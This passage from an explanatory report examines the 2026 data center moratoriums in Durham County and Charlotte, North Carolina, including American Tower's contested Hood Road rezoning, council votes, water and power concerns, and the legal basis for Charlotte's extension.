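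The commissioners tightened the cooling and backup power conditions during the meeting and required applicants to certify their expected electrical load, according to Govly. Larissa Williamson said she didn't know how the county could check those figures, because it has no enforcement powers over electricity use. WFAE calls her a commissioner, but she is not among the five who voted.

Allam also proposed asking companies to disclose their water use, fuel use and fuel type, and all five commissioners supported that change. But she cast the only vote against the moratorium because she opposed the exemption. She argued that a nine-month delay would cost a company money, while the effects on residents' health and finances could last a lifetime.

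### What the exemption's critics want

The Haw River Assembly argues that floor area is a poor measure of a data center's effect on a river. In its example, a dense 99,000-square-foot building cooled by evaporating water could use far more water than an air-cooled building twice as large. The group also warns that a developer could split one campus into several buildings, each just under the limit.

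The county's cooling condition weakens the first example, since a building that relied on evaporation would probably not qualify as closed-loop. But that depends on how the county defines the term, because a system can recirculate the water that runs past the computers and still evaporate other water outside to remove heat. Krop pointed out that even a properly working closed loop needs high-quality water and often chemicals to prevent corrosion and bacteria.

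The group's broader point about size is stronger, especially for electricity. The projects in Charlotte's pipeline give a rough idea of how much power a data center within Durham County's limit could draw. A 100,000-square-foot building would draw about 7 MW at the density of Digital Uptown, the colocation project, about 17 MW at the density of Digital Moore's Chapel, and 24 to 40 MW at the density of AREP Powerhouse. Greensboro's pause, which covers data centers above 10 MW, would stop the two denser versions and allow the first.

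Indy Week gives a much higher number, about 100 MW for an average data center of 20,000 to 100,000 square feet. That average is hard to believe, because at 100 MW even the largest building in that range would use two and a half times as much power per square foot as AREP Powerhouse at its maximum load.

It is harder to tell whether a developer could get around the size limit by splitting up a project. Jones describes the limit for an expansion as 100,000 "total" square feet, which suggests that a company could not keep adding to the same data center. It is less clear whether the county would count separate buildings on one campus together. If it would not, a developer could build five exempt data centers next to each other, totaling half a million square feet.

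The Haw River Assembly wants the county to replace the size limit with thresholds for water withdrawal and electrical load. It also wants every applicant to disclose the expected daily withdrawal, the water source and the full chemical makeup of the cooling discharge before the county considers a permit. The group says the county does not require exempt facilities to disclose their withdrawals. This seems to conflict with Indy Week's report that the board backed Allam's disclosure amendment. The reason may partly be that the amendment has no clear way to enforce its request for the information.

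Thresholds for electricity and water use would fit the group's concerns better than floor area, but the county would need a way to check them. Electricity use would be harder to check, for the reason Williamson gave. For a building on the city's water system, a meter could show whether the owner had kept to a limit.

Other residents wanted no exemptions, and some asked for a 32-month pause. The drought was a large part of their case. By late August the Little River Reservoir was more than twelve feet below normal, and the city was buying water from Cary, according to the Haw River Assembly. At the June hearing, Ashley Daniels had asked what conservation order a data center would receive in a drought and how anyone would enforce it. In August, Emily Sutton, who farms in the north of the county, told commissioners that she did not want to compete with data centers for land and needed water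 to grow food (Platt, 2026, *Durham County Pauses Hyperscale Data Centers*).

Some of the critics returned on September 8. St Dre told the board that residents didn't want RTP to become "the Silicon Valley of the South" and warned of displacement. The commissioners listened but did not discuss changing the pause, according to ABC11's *Durham residents call for stricter data center pause* (2026).

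### Would a large project need city water?

Before the county acted, council member Baker argued that the city's pause already protected most of the county. On May 4, Baker said it was "almost impossible" for a hyperscale data center to end up under county jurisdiction outside RTP. Baker reasoned that such a project would need a lot of water and would have to get it from the city. To connect to the city's system, the owner would need the city to annex the land, which would then be subject to the city's pause and zoning.

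The argument is plausible for a campus that uses millions of gallons a day, but not every data center does. The Central Pines Regional Council says water use ranges from minimal to several million gallons a day, depending on the cooling method. A company that wanted to avoid the city could choose a design that uses very little water, perhaps little enough for wells, though it might use more electricity.

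The claim about annexation rests on Baker's word. The city council votes on agreements to extend utilities, and it considered some at the June 15 meeting where it lengthened the pause. So the council might get to vote on a large new utility connection even if the land stayed outside the city. That would give it some leverage, but not control over zoning.

Baker acknowledged the bigger gap, which is that the city's pause did not stop new data centers in Research Triangle Park (RTP). Most of the county's existing data centers are there, including some that have operated for decades, so their owners could already get the services they needed. Levitan said there was no intention to bring massive hyperscale data centers to the area, but that statement of plans does not bind landowners.

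Jones named Treyburn Corporate Park alongside RTP as a place where companies might want to build or expand data centers under the county's exemption. The county evidently expects some of this development outside RTP, at least at smaller sizes, which raises a further doubt about Baker's argument. His argument applies fairly well to a water-intensive hyperscale campus in the rural north of the county, but the county needed its own pause for RTP and for projects that could manage without city water.

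### What staff have drafted

The permanent rules for data centers are taking longer than the changes to the moratorium rules and the new question on application forms. In late August, Jones said city and county staff were researching the effects of data centers and working with a Central Pines Regional Council group on a model ordinance that local governments across the region could use. Staff were also promoting a survey of residents and meeting with the county's Environmental Affairs Board.

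In its January guide, the regional council advises local governments to write their expectations into the zoning code before a developer applies, and to let an approval expire if construction doesn't start. But the council says it is still learning about data centers and does not claim to be an expert, so Durham's staff cannot copy a finished set of rules from the guide.

Jones expected a draft ordinance by December. Staff planned to begin the adoption process in January 2027 and take the draft to the Planning Commission early that year. They aimed to have county rules in place by May. Neither government appears to have published a draft by early December.

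That schedule leaves about four months for public comment, the commission's review and a final vote. The June amendment ended the commission's review of long moratoriums, but the commission still reviews permanent zoning changes. The planning department is also preparing a complete replacement for the 2006 UDO, so staff will have to carry any new data center rules into the next code.

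## What did American Tower want to build near Reedy Creek, and why did neighbors object?

In Charlotte, much of the public anger centered on one small project. In October 2025 American Tower asked the city to rezone land it owns on Hood Road so it could put a data center beside an existing tower. By late May 2026 nearly 6,000 people had signed a petition against the project. Durham's council, as far as the record shows, had no particular project in mind when it adopted its pause.

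### The site and the filed plan

The property covers about 58 acres along Reedy Creek, with houses nearby. According to American Tower's *Official Community Meeting Report*, the tower site is more than 40 years old, and the company also runs a small data storage facility there. The company wanted to add a 3 MW data center of up to 40,000 square feet, a little under an acre, and finish by mid-2028. Turner (2026) reported in *Company behind controversial new data center in east Charlotte pushes back* that it planned to sell server space to small and medium-sized businesses. Wireless carriers could also link their equipment on the tower to servers next to it.

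The land around the tower is zoned for offices, and the rest is zoned residential. Neither zoning allowed the new building, so the company filed petition 2025-120 to request a conditional rezoning to general commercial use. Data centers in Charlotte rarely need city approval, but this one did, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council to finally debate data centers freeze* (2026). Of the four projects in the city's pipeline, it was the only one the council could still reject.

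American Tower first asked for commercial zoning on all 58 acres. At a December meeting, residents worried that a larger data center could follow, and some asked the company to leave the back of the property residential. The company agreed. The March version of its *Overall Rezoning Exhibit* (2026) would make only 12.4 acres commercial (news reports usually give 10) and keep the other 45.7 acres residential, with no development proposed there.

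Only the plan's written conditions, not American Tower's slides or press statements, would bind the company and later owners. On several subjects, the company told residents more than it wrote into the plan.

| Subject | What the company told residents | What the March plan would require |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 40,000 square feet, in one-story modules | At most 40,000 square feet and 40 feet high |
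| Power | About 2% of what a hyperscale data center uses | No limit |
| Water | Closed-loop cooling, with no effect on the local supply | Closed-loop cooling for "primary cooling operations," with no limit on water use |
| Noise and generators | Heating and cooling about as loud as an office building's | No condition on either |
| Buffers and open land | Heavy buffering from homes, most of the site undeveloped, perhaps a greenway | A 25-foot landscaped yard; gifts of creekside land and about 13 acres of parkland still under discussion |

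### How the opposition grew

Fifty residents attended the company's official community meeting, held over Zoom on December 1, 2025. They asked about home values, health, wildlife and their utility bills. Collin Brown, the company's zoning lawyer, compared the project to the IT room in an office building and promised to bring a technical expert to the next meeting. The company scheduled another Zoom meeting for December 18, according to *Real estate developer announces community meeting for proposed data center* (Turner, 2025). American Tower hoped the council would decide as early as February 16.

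In April, WCCB Charlotte's *Thousands oppose a data center in residential East Charlotte* reported residents' complaints that American Tower had yet to hold any community meetings. The company's own report contradicts them, but it also suggests why some people near the site had never heard from the company. American Tower mailed its invitations to property owners and representatives of neighborhood groups. About 20 of the houses on its list belonged to corporate landlords such as Invitation Homes and Progress Residential, whose tenants would not have received a letter unless the landlord passed it on.

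The Charlotte branch of the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL) started the main petition. It also went door to door near the site, Carolina Public Press reported. In *Organizing Meeting*, a notice for an April 11 event on the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network's website, organizers pointed out that residents of nearby Matthews had recently stopped a data center. The Matthews project would have covered 123 acres. The organizers also put the Hood Road building at 50,000 square feet, a quarter more than the plan allowed.

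The petition had about 3,200 signatures in early April, according to WSOC-TV's *East Charlotte residents oppose new data center project*. It had about 4,200 later that month and nearly 5,000 by May 8. By May 26, when the council held a hearing on the moratorium, it had nearly 6,000, according to WHQR's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing* (2026). It is unclear how many signers lived near Hood Road. The protests were small, with around 15 people on April 20 and about 50 on May 26.

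The petition sought to stop the project on the grounds that it would use huge amounts of electricity and water, raise utility bills and pollute the area. A separate Change.org petition, *Stop the Data Center in East Charlotte's Backyard*, drew only 626 signatures but made more detailed demands. It called for a no vote on the rezoning, a moratorium on data centers in residential zones, and full disclosure of water and energy use.

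In Liberation News' *People's Movement Passes a Data Center Moratorium in Charlotte, North Carolina*, PSL went well beyond Hood Road and called for a statewide ban on data center construction and socialist control of AI. Some opponents wanted much less. Apryl Alexander, a public health professional who spoke at the April 20 protest, said talking with the developer about protections for the community would ease some of her concerns, according to WFAE's *East Charlotte residents protest data center development during rezoning hearing* (2026).

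That protest fell on the day scheduled for the council's public hearing on the rezoning, but the hearing did not take place. A few days earlier, American Tower had asked to delay it until May 18 so the company could meet with more residents. The council agreed unanimously, according to tldrgov's *City Council Zoning Meeting* (2026). The city later re-advertised the hearing for June 15. A final vote on May 18 was unlikely, though some residents expected one, because the company's original schedule had left almost four weeks between the hearing and the decision.

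### How small is it?

American Tower answered most objections by saying the facility would be about 2 percent of the size and power of a hyperscale data center. A comparison with the two hyperscale campuses planned in Charlotte supports this. The building would have about 2 to 3 percent of the floor area of either campus and use 1 percent or less of the power.

The objection about electricity bills is weak for this site because another 3 MW would add very little to the power Duke Energy has to supply. The two hyperscale campuses would draw 700 to 900 MW between them. WHQR noted that the petition had become a focus for fears about hyperscale data centers even though the project was not one.

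Brown's comparison with an office IT room understates the project's power demand, because 3 MW is roughly what 2,500 homes use. The plan also limits floor area but not power, so at the power density of AREP Powerhouse, the same 40,000 square feet could draw 10 to 16 MW. American Tower has given no sign of wanting that much.

Supporters of the Change.org petition complained that the company had not said how many megawatts it would use. The City of Charlotte's slides included the figure of 3 MW by June 1, after nearly 6,000 people had signed the main petition. The company could have easily answered this complaint by including a 3 MW limit in its plan.

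### Water and chemicals

North Carolina was in a drought that spring, and Alexander told WCCB Charlotte that water restrictions made the project more disturbing. American Tower replied that its closed-loop system would not draw from the local supply and would use 99.99 percent less water per day than a hyperscale facility.

The plan addresses the objection about water use better than the others, since closed-loop cooling would be a binding condition. But the condition applies only to "primary" cooling, so a building might meet it and still evaporate some water, as with Durham County's exemption. A daily limit on water use would have covered this case.

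Jeffrey Shen, a PSL member who lives near the site, told WSOC-TV that cooling systems contain toxic chemicals that could leak into the neighborhood and the preserve. Closed-loop cooling does not remove this risk, because the loop often contains treatment chemicals. The company described its facilities as "non-hazardous," but the plan has no conditions on coolants or spill containment, though the city's stormwater rules would apply.

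Nia Anderson, who lives half a mile away, asked who would pay to connect her home to the public water supply if the project affected the groundwater. The plan does not propose a well, so a coolant leak seems the likelier risk to her water. The company has not committed to a type of coolant or an amount to keep on site, and the seriousness of that risk depends on both.

### Noise

Cooling equipment in a data center runs day and night, and the Change.org petition raised this as a problem for the families next door. American Tower told residents that it would use soundproofing to meet local noise limits at the property line. That promise adds little, because the company would have to obey those limits anyway.

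The missing noise condition is a weakness in the plan. American Tower had already paid for an engineering study of noise at a similar, slightly larger project in New Jersey. That study, *ATC Mount Royal Data Storage Facility, East Greenwich Township, NJ* (Conaway and Poling, 2026), is dated March 9, the same day as the revised conditions for Charlotte. The Charlotte plan includes no comparable study, no decibel limit and no restriction on when the company could test backup generators. Without an estimate of the sound at the nearest homes, neither side could show whether the noise would be a nuisance.

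### The creek, the preserve and the alternative of houses

Reedy Creek Nature Preserve is about a mile from the site, so the project would not take its land. The creek on the company's property is a more immediate concern, and one person at the December meeting pointed out that the facility would be close to streams and wetlands. The company has offered to give Mecklenburg County the land along the creek, which would help protect the creek, but the March plan still describes that commitment as under discussion.

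Brown's best argument was that the existing zoning allows houses, which would clear more of the open land and bring more traffic. City traffic engineers estimated that 144 houses would generate 1,411 car trips a day and the company's project 523 (Carpenter, 2026, *Rezoning Transportation Analysis*). Even 523 trips is hard to reconcile with Brown's assurance that there would be no additional traffic. That project's estimate may be high because the company's plan also allows offices, while a data center needs few workers on site.

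The comparison with houses assumes that someone would build them. The estimate of 144 houses counts all 58 acres, including the land under the tower and in the creek's floodplain. As long as American Tower keeps its tower, a smaller subdivision or no construction seems more likely.

### A data center in a residential area

The filed documents best support the objection about location. The recommended use for the site on Charlotte's long-range policy map is a residential neighborhood, and the company's drawings show the data center next to one. Dimple Ajmera, an at-large council member who lives near the site, thought a residential area was probably the wrong place for it. Ajmera also told Axios that data centers were concentrating in the "crescent," the arc of generally poorer neighborhoods around the center of Charlotte, and called this an environmental justice issue.

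American Tower replied that the tower was already there and that the data center had to be close to it to work as intended. Brown added that the existing office zoning did not match the policy map either. These are reasons to treat the site differently from an empty lot, but a commercial building would depart from the city's plan just as much.

Greg Asciutto, who directs the community group Charlotte EAST, warned that approval would set a "disastrous" precedent for the whole city. Approval would not legally bind the council, which decides each rezoning separately, but other developers could cite it when asking for a similar exception. Rejecting the petition would not have stopped data centers from being built next to homes where zoning already allowed them.

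### Where the application stands

The June 15 hearing never took place. The council adopted the moratorium a week earlier, and the city said it would not consider the petition until after November 5, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte delays data center hearing after 150‑day moratorium* (2026). On October 26 the council unanimously extended the pause, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). The extension delayed consideration of the petition by up to another year.

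The petition still appears to be pending. As of early December 2026, neither American Tower nor the city seems to have announced a withdrawal or a new version of the March plan. City staff expect the rezoning process to resume when the moratorium ends. If the moratorium runs its full length, the first public hearing will come at least two years after American Tower applied, and the company will almost certainly miss its target of finishing construction by mid-2028.

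By then the city may have new rules for data centers, and they would probably apply to Hood Road. American Tower has no vested right to the new building. Permit choice is unlikely to help the company either, because it has requested a rezoning and has not applied for a permit under the current zoning. The council could also reject the petition.

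## How did Charlotte's council go from a tied vote to a unanimous pause?

On April 27, 2026, Charlotte's city council split 5–5 over whether to hold a public hearing on a data center pause, and Mayor Vi Lyles broke the tie by voting no. Six weeks later the council unanimously adopted a 150-day pause. The shift was smaller than it looks, because the members who voted no in April mostly wanted more information first and said they were open to a pause later.

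### The April 27 tie

Council member Dimple Ajmera had already told WFAE (2026) that city planners needed three to six months to write rules and that "until then, we need a pause." On April 27 she moved to hold a hearing, which the council needed before it could vote on a pause.

Government Technology's *Charlotte, N.C., Mayor's Vote Chills Data Center Moratorium*, a reprint of a Charlotte Observer article, gives the roll call. Joi Mayo, JD Mazuera Arias, LaWana Mayfield and Victoria Watlington voted with Ajmera. Dante Anderson, Ed Driggs, Malcolm Graham, James Mitchell and Kimberly Owens voted no. Renee Johnson was absent. The mayor votes only to break a tie.

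Lyles did not want to discuss the subject "without having some research and some information around it." She cited the same three-to-six-month estimate, but as a reason to wait. The estimate better supports Ajmera's position, because developers could keep filing by-right plans under the old rules while staff worked on new ones.

Driggs thought a pause was the right thing to do, but objected that the council did not know which projects were in the pipeline or how a pause would affect them. Owens did not want to hear from a room full of people before she understood her own views. She also worried about the message a moratorium would send, and thought pushing data centers offshore was riskier than choosing good sites for them away from homes.

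Mazuera Arias, whose east Charlotte district includes the American Tower site, said he was "deeply frustrated." He had asked the city attorney about data centers when he took office in December, and Mayfield had raised the subject in 2023.

The mayor's vote probably delayed the hearing by about two weeks. The council held the hearing on May 26. It could not have done so much before May 11, because a pause of more than 60 days required roughly two weeks' notice.

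### The May 11 briefing

Lyles put data centers on the agenda for May 11. Staff told the council that one data center under construction near University Place could use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer, about as much as 4,000 homes use, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns*. Mayfield asked what modern data centers cost residents and how the city could make companies cover that cost.

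The council could not ask Duke Energy its questions about electricity. The utility was invited but did not attend, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium*.

Acting also carried legal risks. The state's down-zoning law could block new limits in districts where Charlotte already allowed data centers, and Chatham County's lawsuit was less than three weeks old. Mazuera Arias said that "legal risk should not take precedence over human risk."

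The council voted to hold a hearing on May 26 and sent the issue to its Transportation, Planning and Development Committee. It planned to vote on June 8 on a 150-day pause, which was in the middle of the planners' estimate.

### The May 26 hearing

About 50 protesters gathered outside the government center before the hearing, some with signs calling for a ban. Robert Dawkins, political director of the advocacy group Action NC, wanted the city to use a pause to require on-site renewable energy, strict limits on water use, and community benefits agreements, in which a developer promises benefits to the surrounding neighborhood. He later said the group did not oppose data centers outright.

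The audience packed the main chamber, and 36 people signed up to speak. Most supported a pause, though WHQR counted at least three opponents. Ashley Fahey of the Charlotte Ledger, a business newsletter, said in WFAE's *Speakers at public hearing mostly in favor of data center moratorium* (2026) that about five people had spoken neutrally or against it, many of them from the real estate industry.

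Water was a major subject because of the drought. Catawba Riverkeeper Brandon Jones, an advocate for the river, said data centers were not open about their water use. He feared their growth would commit too much of the local supply and leave the region less able to respond to a drought. Other speakers cited a data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, that had used 30 million gallons without paying while nearby residents had low water pressure.

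Damien Williams, who teaches data science at UNC Charlotte, argued that the public could not rely on data center companies or for-profit utilities to police themselves. Antoinette Mingo, who lives in University City, worried about the heat data centers give off. Teachers talked about their struggles with AI in the classroom, which a zoning pause would do little to solve.

Kasey Moraveck, a lawyer with the Southern Environmental Law Center, made the most specific proposal. She asked the city to treat hyperscale data centers as a new industrial use and require a special use permit for each one. The public could then comment on a large project even if the project did not need a rezoning. Other speakers asked for environmental and health assessments, limits on size, and mandatory closed-loop cooling.

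Some speakers also wanted the council to cancel approvals for data centers already under construction. Opponents of the pause replied that a moratorium could not cancel existing approvals, and state law supports that position.

### The case against a pause

Audience members shouted at and booed the opponents. Collin Brown, the zoning lawyer for American Tower, struggled to be heard as he argued that data centers were becoming critical infrastructure, "just like utilities and roads."

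Brown's comparison is a reasonable argument against a permanent ban, but a weak one against a five-month pause that let existing data centers keep running. It also gives little support to by-right approval. Governments plan roads and regulate utilities closely because so many people depend on them, and Williams wanted roughly the same oversight for data centers.

Opponents also said that people were applying claims about hyperscale sites to all data centers. This objection was fair for small projects like American Tower's, which the pause would also stop because Charlotte's definition of a data center has no size limit. Staff proposed an exemption for facilities that mainly serve an organization's own operations. It would cover a hospital's server room, but not a small data center that rents space to other companies.

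The council could have limited the pause to large projects, as Greensboro did in August. The argument for including small ones is that neighbors can have reasonable concerns about noise or location even when a project puts little load on the grid. A size limit would also have exempted the project that caused much of the anger.

The size of the two hyperscale campuses was a good reason to review the rules, though. WHQR's *Charlotte City Council to host public meeting on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026) reported that an inventory of the city's tax parcels had found one million square feet of server rooms, IT closets and data centers. The two campuses would add about 3.6 million square feet.

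Third, the opponents argued that the city and the industry should work together on standards before any ban. Rob Nanfelt, who leads the Real Estate and Building Industry Coalition, later said that he had no problem with a task force on new rules, but that a moratorium made him worry about what the city intended to do next.

The best reply to this is permit choice, which would have let developers keep the old rules by filing complete applications while the city spent five months writing standards without a pause. This reply holds only if the city can adopt meaningful new rules. Opponents doubted that too, arguing that the down-zoning law would not let Charlotte change what it already allowed by right.

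Bruce Thompson, a public policy lawyer at the firm Parker Poe, had warned before the hearing that a pause could tell companies they were unwelcome. He cited an 18-month state moratorium on wind energy in 2017, which he said the industry took to mean no projects for three to five years, and looked at other states. He also pointed out that a large data center can become a county's biggest property taxpayer, as Google did in Caldwell County and Apple did in Catawba County.

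Thompson did not reject moratoriums altogether, describing them as a "time out" that gives officials time to learn. He advised cities to have a clear goal and include data center operators in the work that follows. The comparison with wind energy, which seemed weak when Charlotte was considering a five-month pause, fits better now that the pause could last about 16 months.

### The committee meeting and the June 8 vote

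At the committee's June 1 meeting, Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig said the city would accept no new data center applications during the pause. *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium* (Montes Lara, 2026) reports that a developer who had already submitted a full set of construction plans would be exempt. This exemption is more generous than state law, which would let the city hold a complete by-right application until the pause ended.

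The City of Charlotte slides for the meeting also covered the written statements that state law requires. Staff listed no alternatives in the statement that must address alternatives to a moratorium, only environmental concerns, the growing size of data centers and the city's limited legal authority. If the ordinance does not go further than the slides, it has much the same weakness that Eco TIP West alleged in Chatham County's.

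A week later, every council member present voted for the pause, which would last until November 5 or until the city adopted new standards, whichever came first. Supporters applauded and chanted. Ramsey reported in *Charlotte halts new data center construction, joining growing group in NC* that they booed when council members mentioned the growing popularity of AI, and that one man interrupted with questions about an approved data center in west Charlotte.

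City Attorney Andrea Leslie-Fite told the council that the pause could not apply to projects it had already approved. The council also heard that stopping those projects could expose the city to serious legal consequences at taxpayers' expense, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers* (2026).

### What changed between April and June

None of the five members who voted no in April seems to have fully explained in public why they voted yes in June. Anderson came closest when she said, "We are learning as we go." She said data centers were not a new issue, but that the city needed to understand the larger ones, which use more electricity and water and are often closer to where people live.

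The simplest explanation is that the members who had voted no got what they had asked for. Staff briefed them on May 11, before the public hearing, and by June 1 had answered Driggs's question about the pipeline with a list of four projects. The pause would delay only one of them, American Tower's. That made it much less risky for the city than trying to stop projects with vested rights, and the council gave up little development that it had already approved.

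Public pressure probably mattered too. The petition against American Tower's project kept growing through May. *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (Fahey, 2026) also points to the competitive mayoral race expected in 2027, in which local politicians would need the support of influential Democratic groups. This motive is plausible, but Fahey quotes no council member who gave it as a reason.

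Fahey reported that the pause was believed to be Charlotte's first citywide moratorium on new development, at least in modern times. Johnson, who had missed the April vote, said she used to call moratorium the "m word" because nobody would have mentioned the idea a year earlier.

People who follow development in the city disagreed about whether the vote was part of a wider turn against growth. Nanfelt thought the council was becoming "very anti-business." Douglas Welton, who chairs the city's planning commission, saw factions forming on the council but thought fear of data centers was the main reason for this vote. Liz Morrell, a researcher at the Charlotte Urban Institute, also thought data centers were a special case and would be surprised by moratoriums on other kinds of building.

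The council's other decisions that night give some support to Welton and Morrell. It voted 10–1 for $3.9 million in incentives for two companies, Averitt Express and Capital Group.

### The focus group and the task force

The city divided the 150 days in half. Staff would study other cities' rules and the effects of data centers until August 22, then propose any code changes by November 5. The Office of Sustainability led the staff team, which also included city planners, lawyers, Charlotte Water and the county's public health department.

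The city sought public participation through a focus group, which met on July 9. It suspended the group the next day after critics said the process lacked transparency. WFAE (2026) reported that The Charlotte Observer had found that the city convened the group without public notice and was still recruiting members on the day of the first meeting.

Despite the secrecy, the membership was fairly mixed. The City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026), a slide deck from August 3, lists 19 members. Nine were residents or neighborhood representatives, and two came from environmental groups. Three worked in commercial development, and one was Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition. Four members had spoken at the May hearing.

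The city replaced the focus group with a task force and recorded its meetings for the public. Each of the 11 council members chose one representative, and staff added people from advisory boards, business districts and other organizations. The City of Charlotte's *Data Centers* (2026), an announcement from August 18, lists 19 people, including Dawkins and Welton. Four people from the focus group returned, but Diorio did not, and nobody on the list represents a data center company. Industry experts could still attend as advisers. Limiting the industry to an advisory role falls a little short of Thompson's advice to include operators, though it may have helped residents trust the group.

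Staff planned seven task force meetings between August 14 and September 24, the last one only if needed, to cover nine parts of a data center policy. That allowed at most 16.5 hours, or less than two hours per part. Because the first meeting came five weeks after the city suspended the focus group, the members had little time before the November deadline.

The city held six public meetings in September, four in person and two online. Residents could ask questions and hear which decisions belonged to the city, the county or the state.

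### The city's survey and the statewide poll

The city also ran a survey from August 25 to October 2. It asked people to rank their priorities and concerns about data centers and to pick solutions they might support, according to the City of Charlotte's *City Outlines Data Center Engagement Opportunities for Community* (2026). The city's FAQ page, last updated two days after the extension vote, does not include the results. Since anyone interested could take the survey, the results would be more useful for identifying concerns than for measuring how many residents wanted a pause.

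News coverage of the extension reported that 42 percent favored a pause or opposed more development. That figure comes from a separate statewide poll that SurveyUSA conducted on October 7–11 for the television stations WSOC and WRAL. SurveyUSA first told North Carolina adults that data centers can bring investment and tax revenue but can also need large amounts of electricity and water, then asked what approach the state should take.

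WSOC-TV's *WSOC/WRAL poll finds North Carolinians are split on data center development* (2026) reported that 43 percent of respondents supported at least some development, including 37 percent who would allow it only if data centers paid the full cost of their energy, water and infrastructure. Another 29 percent opposed any more development. By subtraction, about 6 percent wanted the state to encourage development and about 13 percent wanted a temporary pause. The remaining 15 percent or so chose none of these.

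Political expert Chris Cooper was a little surprised by the split result because he had expected most people to oppose data centers. But "split" is slightly misleading, because nearly four in five respondents wanted either some kind of stop or a requirement that companies cover their own costs, and very few wanted the state to promote the industry.

The poll is weak evidence for or against Charlotte's extension because it covered the whole state and its question was about long-term policy. Someone who wanted data centers to pay their full costs could easily support a local pause to write rules, but would count in the poll as a supporter of development.

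### The road to the October extension

By September it was clear that the new rules would not be ready. At a committee meeting on September 8, Craig said staff might ask for nine more months to work on issues such as air pollution monitoring and noise limits, according to WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026). The committee agreed.

WSOC-TV's *Committee recommends longer pause on Charlotte data center approvals* attributes the request to the task force instead. The task force wanted more time to hear from residents, coordinate with state agencies and study other cities. It also argued that Charlotte should adopt all its rule changes at once, because making them piecemeal could lead to more moratoriums and leave businesses uncertain.

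This argument has some merit, since a developer cannot design a building around a noise limit that may change six months later. But adopting all the rules together also delays simple ones, such as requiring a noise study for every application, until the hardest one is ready.

On September 28 the council scheduled a hearing for October 12. By then the proposal had grown from nine months to as many as 11. *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* (Turner, 2026) reported that residents at the hearing asked for the extension and workers asked the council to end the pause. One resident, Marjorie Storch, said there was no reason to rush when there was "ample evidence of risk."

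The council voted unanimously on October 26 to extend the pause to no later than October 18, 2027. Owens, who had voted against even a hearing in April, said the council had no other option, according to *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months* (Turner, 2026).

Members said they were mainly waiting for the state legislature, which was considering a two-year statewide moratorium, rules for data centers and changes to local governments' powers. Mazuera Arias hoped the state would give back some of the city's authority over land use. Mayfield wanted to know how far data centers would have to be from homes.

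### The unions' objection

Labor unions had told several council members that the pause was keeping union members from getting new work. Anderson called data centers an economic opportunity that was spreading across the country.

In WSOC-TV's *City Council plans to vote on whether to extend data center pause* (2026), Jessica Wilson, a union electrician, said steady work on data centers had helped her buy a house and pay off debt. She said a typical assignment lasted 18 to 24 months. But she shared some of the neighbors' worries and did not want to build anything that would hurt her child or her community.

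The pause did not end work on the two hyperscale campuses, so any job losses would come mostly after crews finish those projects. A large project can take years to plan and approve, and a pause of up to 16 months could leave crews with a gap before the next one. The number of jobs lost is hard to estimate because electricians can also work on other buildings or on data centers outside the city.

### Does the extension meet the legal test?

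State law allows an extension only if the city took the feasible steps it had promised and new facts justify the extra time. In August, staff described the first requirement to the council as "good-faith efforts." That is looser than the statute, which doesn't allow an extension if the city skipped a promised step it could have taken, even if it tried hard.

The table compares what the city planned in June, according to the committee slides and the FAQ page, with what it had done by the October vote.

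| Planned in June | Progress by October 26 |
|---|---|
| An environmental consultant would do independent research and make recommendations | The World Resources Institute, a research nonprofit, wrote a report on the effects, without direct recommendations for Charlotte's rules |
| A staff group would study other cities and recommend policies | The group met, and staff presented possible changes in August |
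| Staff would consult the council and residents | Six public meetings, a survey and a task force, after the failed focus group |
| Staff would propose any necessary code changes between August 23 and November 5 | The city still planned to work with a consultant on policy language |

The city has a decent case on the first requirement because it did much of what it had planned. The weak points are the consultant's recommendations and the code changes. The city could argue that writing good rules in 150 days was not feasible. A developer would probably answer that the city chose the schedule and lost five weeks to a focus group it had set up badly.

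The second requirement looks harder to meet. In September the city said it wanted an extension because it needed more time to look at the World Resources Institute's research and because staff had to study possible rules on cooling and on verifying a data center's capacity, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026). Specific findings from that research could count as new facts if the council did not know them in June. Needing more time is not in itself a new fact, because otherwise any city could extend a pause by working slowly.

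Waiting for the legislature has a similar problem as a reason to extend the moratorium. Staff told the committee on June 1 that they had identified at least nine state bills on data centers, so the possibility of new state law was already known when the council chose 150 days. A bill that was introduced or advanced after June would be better evidence of changed conditions, but the extension ordinance would need to name it and explain why it affects the city's work.

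A developer could also challenge the moratorium's length. In April, Leslie-Fite told the council that a moratorium should last the "least restrictive amount of time possible." Staff first suggested nine more months, which would have ended in early August 2027, but the council allowed more than 11. If the ordinance does not explain the extra ten weeks, a developer could argue that the city's own staff thought they could finish sooner.

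An extension also requires an account of the alternatives, and the task force's argument against piecemeal rules may help the city meet that requirement. One alternative was to adopt the easier rules in November and let the pause end, and the task force gave the council a reason to reject it. Staff's June slides did not include a reason for rejecting alternatives to the original pause.

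## Which Charlotte projects did the pause stop?

The pause stopped only one of the four data centers on the city's June list, American Tower's 3 MW project in east Charlotte. The other three, which total 712 to 912 MW, could go ahead. The pause also keeps developers from applying to build new data centers, an effect that may matter more but is much harder to measure.

### What the ordinance covers

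During the pause, Charlotte does not accept, process or approve applications for new "telecommunications and data storage facilities," its code's term for data centers. Part of the city's definition is that only employees go inside.

City staff proposed exempting computing that mainly supports an organization's own operations and is not sold as a primary service to users elsewhere. The local group Sustain Charlotte argued for this approach in *Charlotte needs time to get data center policy right*, saying that a pause should not keep hospitals, universities or manufacturers from running the servers they need for daily work.

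The exemption that staff proposed has no size limit. A bank could apparently build a 50 MW data center during the pause if it used the computers only for its own accounts and payments, while a 3 MW building that rents out servers would have to wait. People living near the bank's data center would have at least as much reason to worry about noise as those living near the smaller building.

### The four projects on the city's list

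The sizes, power figures and exemptions in this table come from the City of Charlotte's June 1 slides. The information in the last column comes from later reports and industry directories.

| Project | Floor area (square feet) | Power | Type | Under the pause | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AREP Powerhouse | 1,250,100 | 300–500 MW | Hyperscale | Exempt | Not known to have opened; expected in 2027 |
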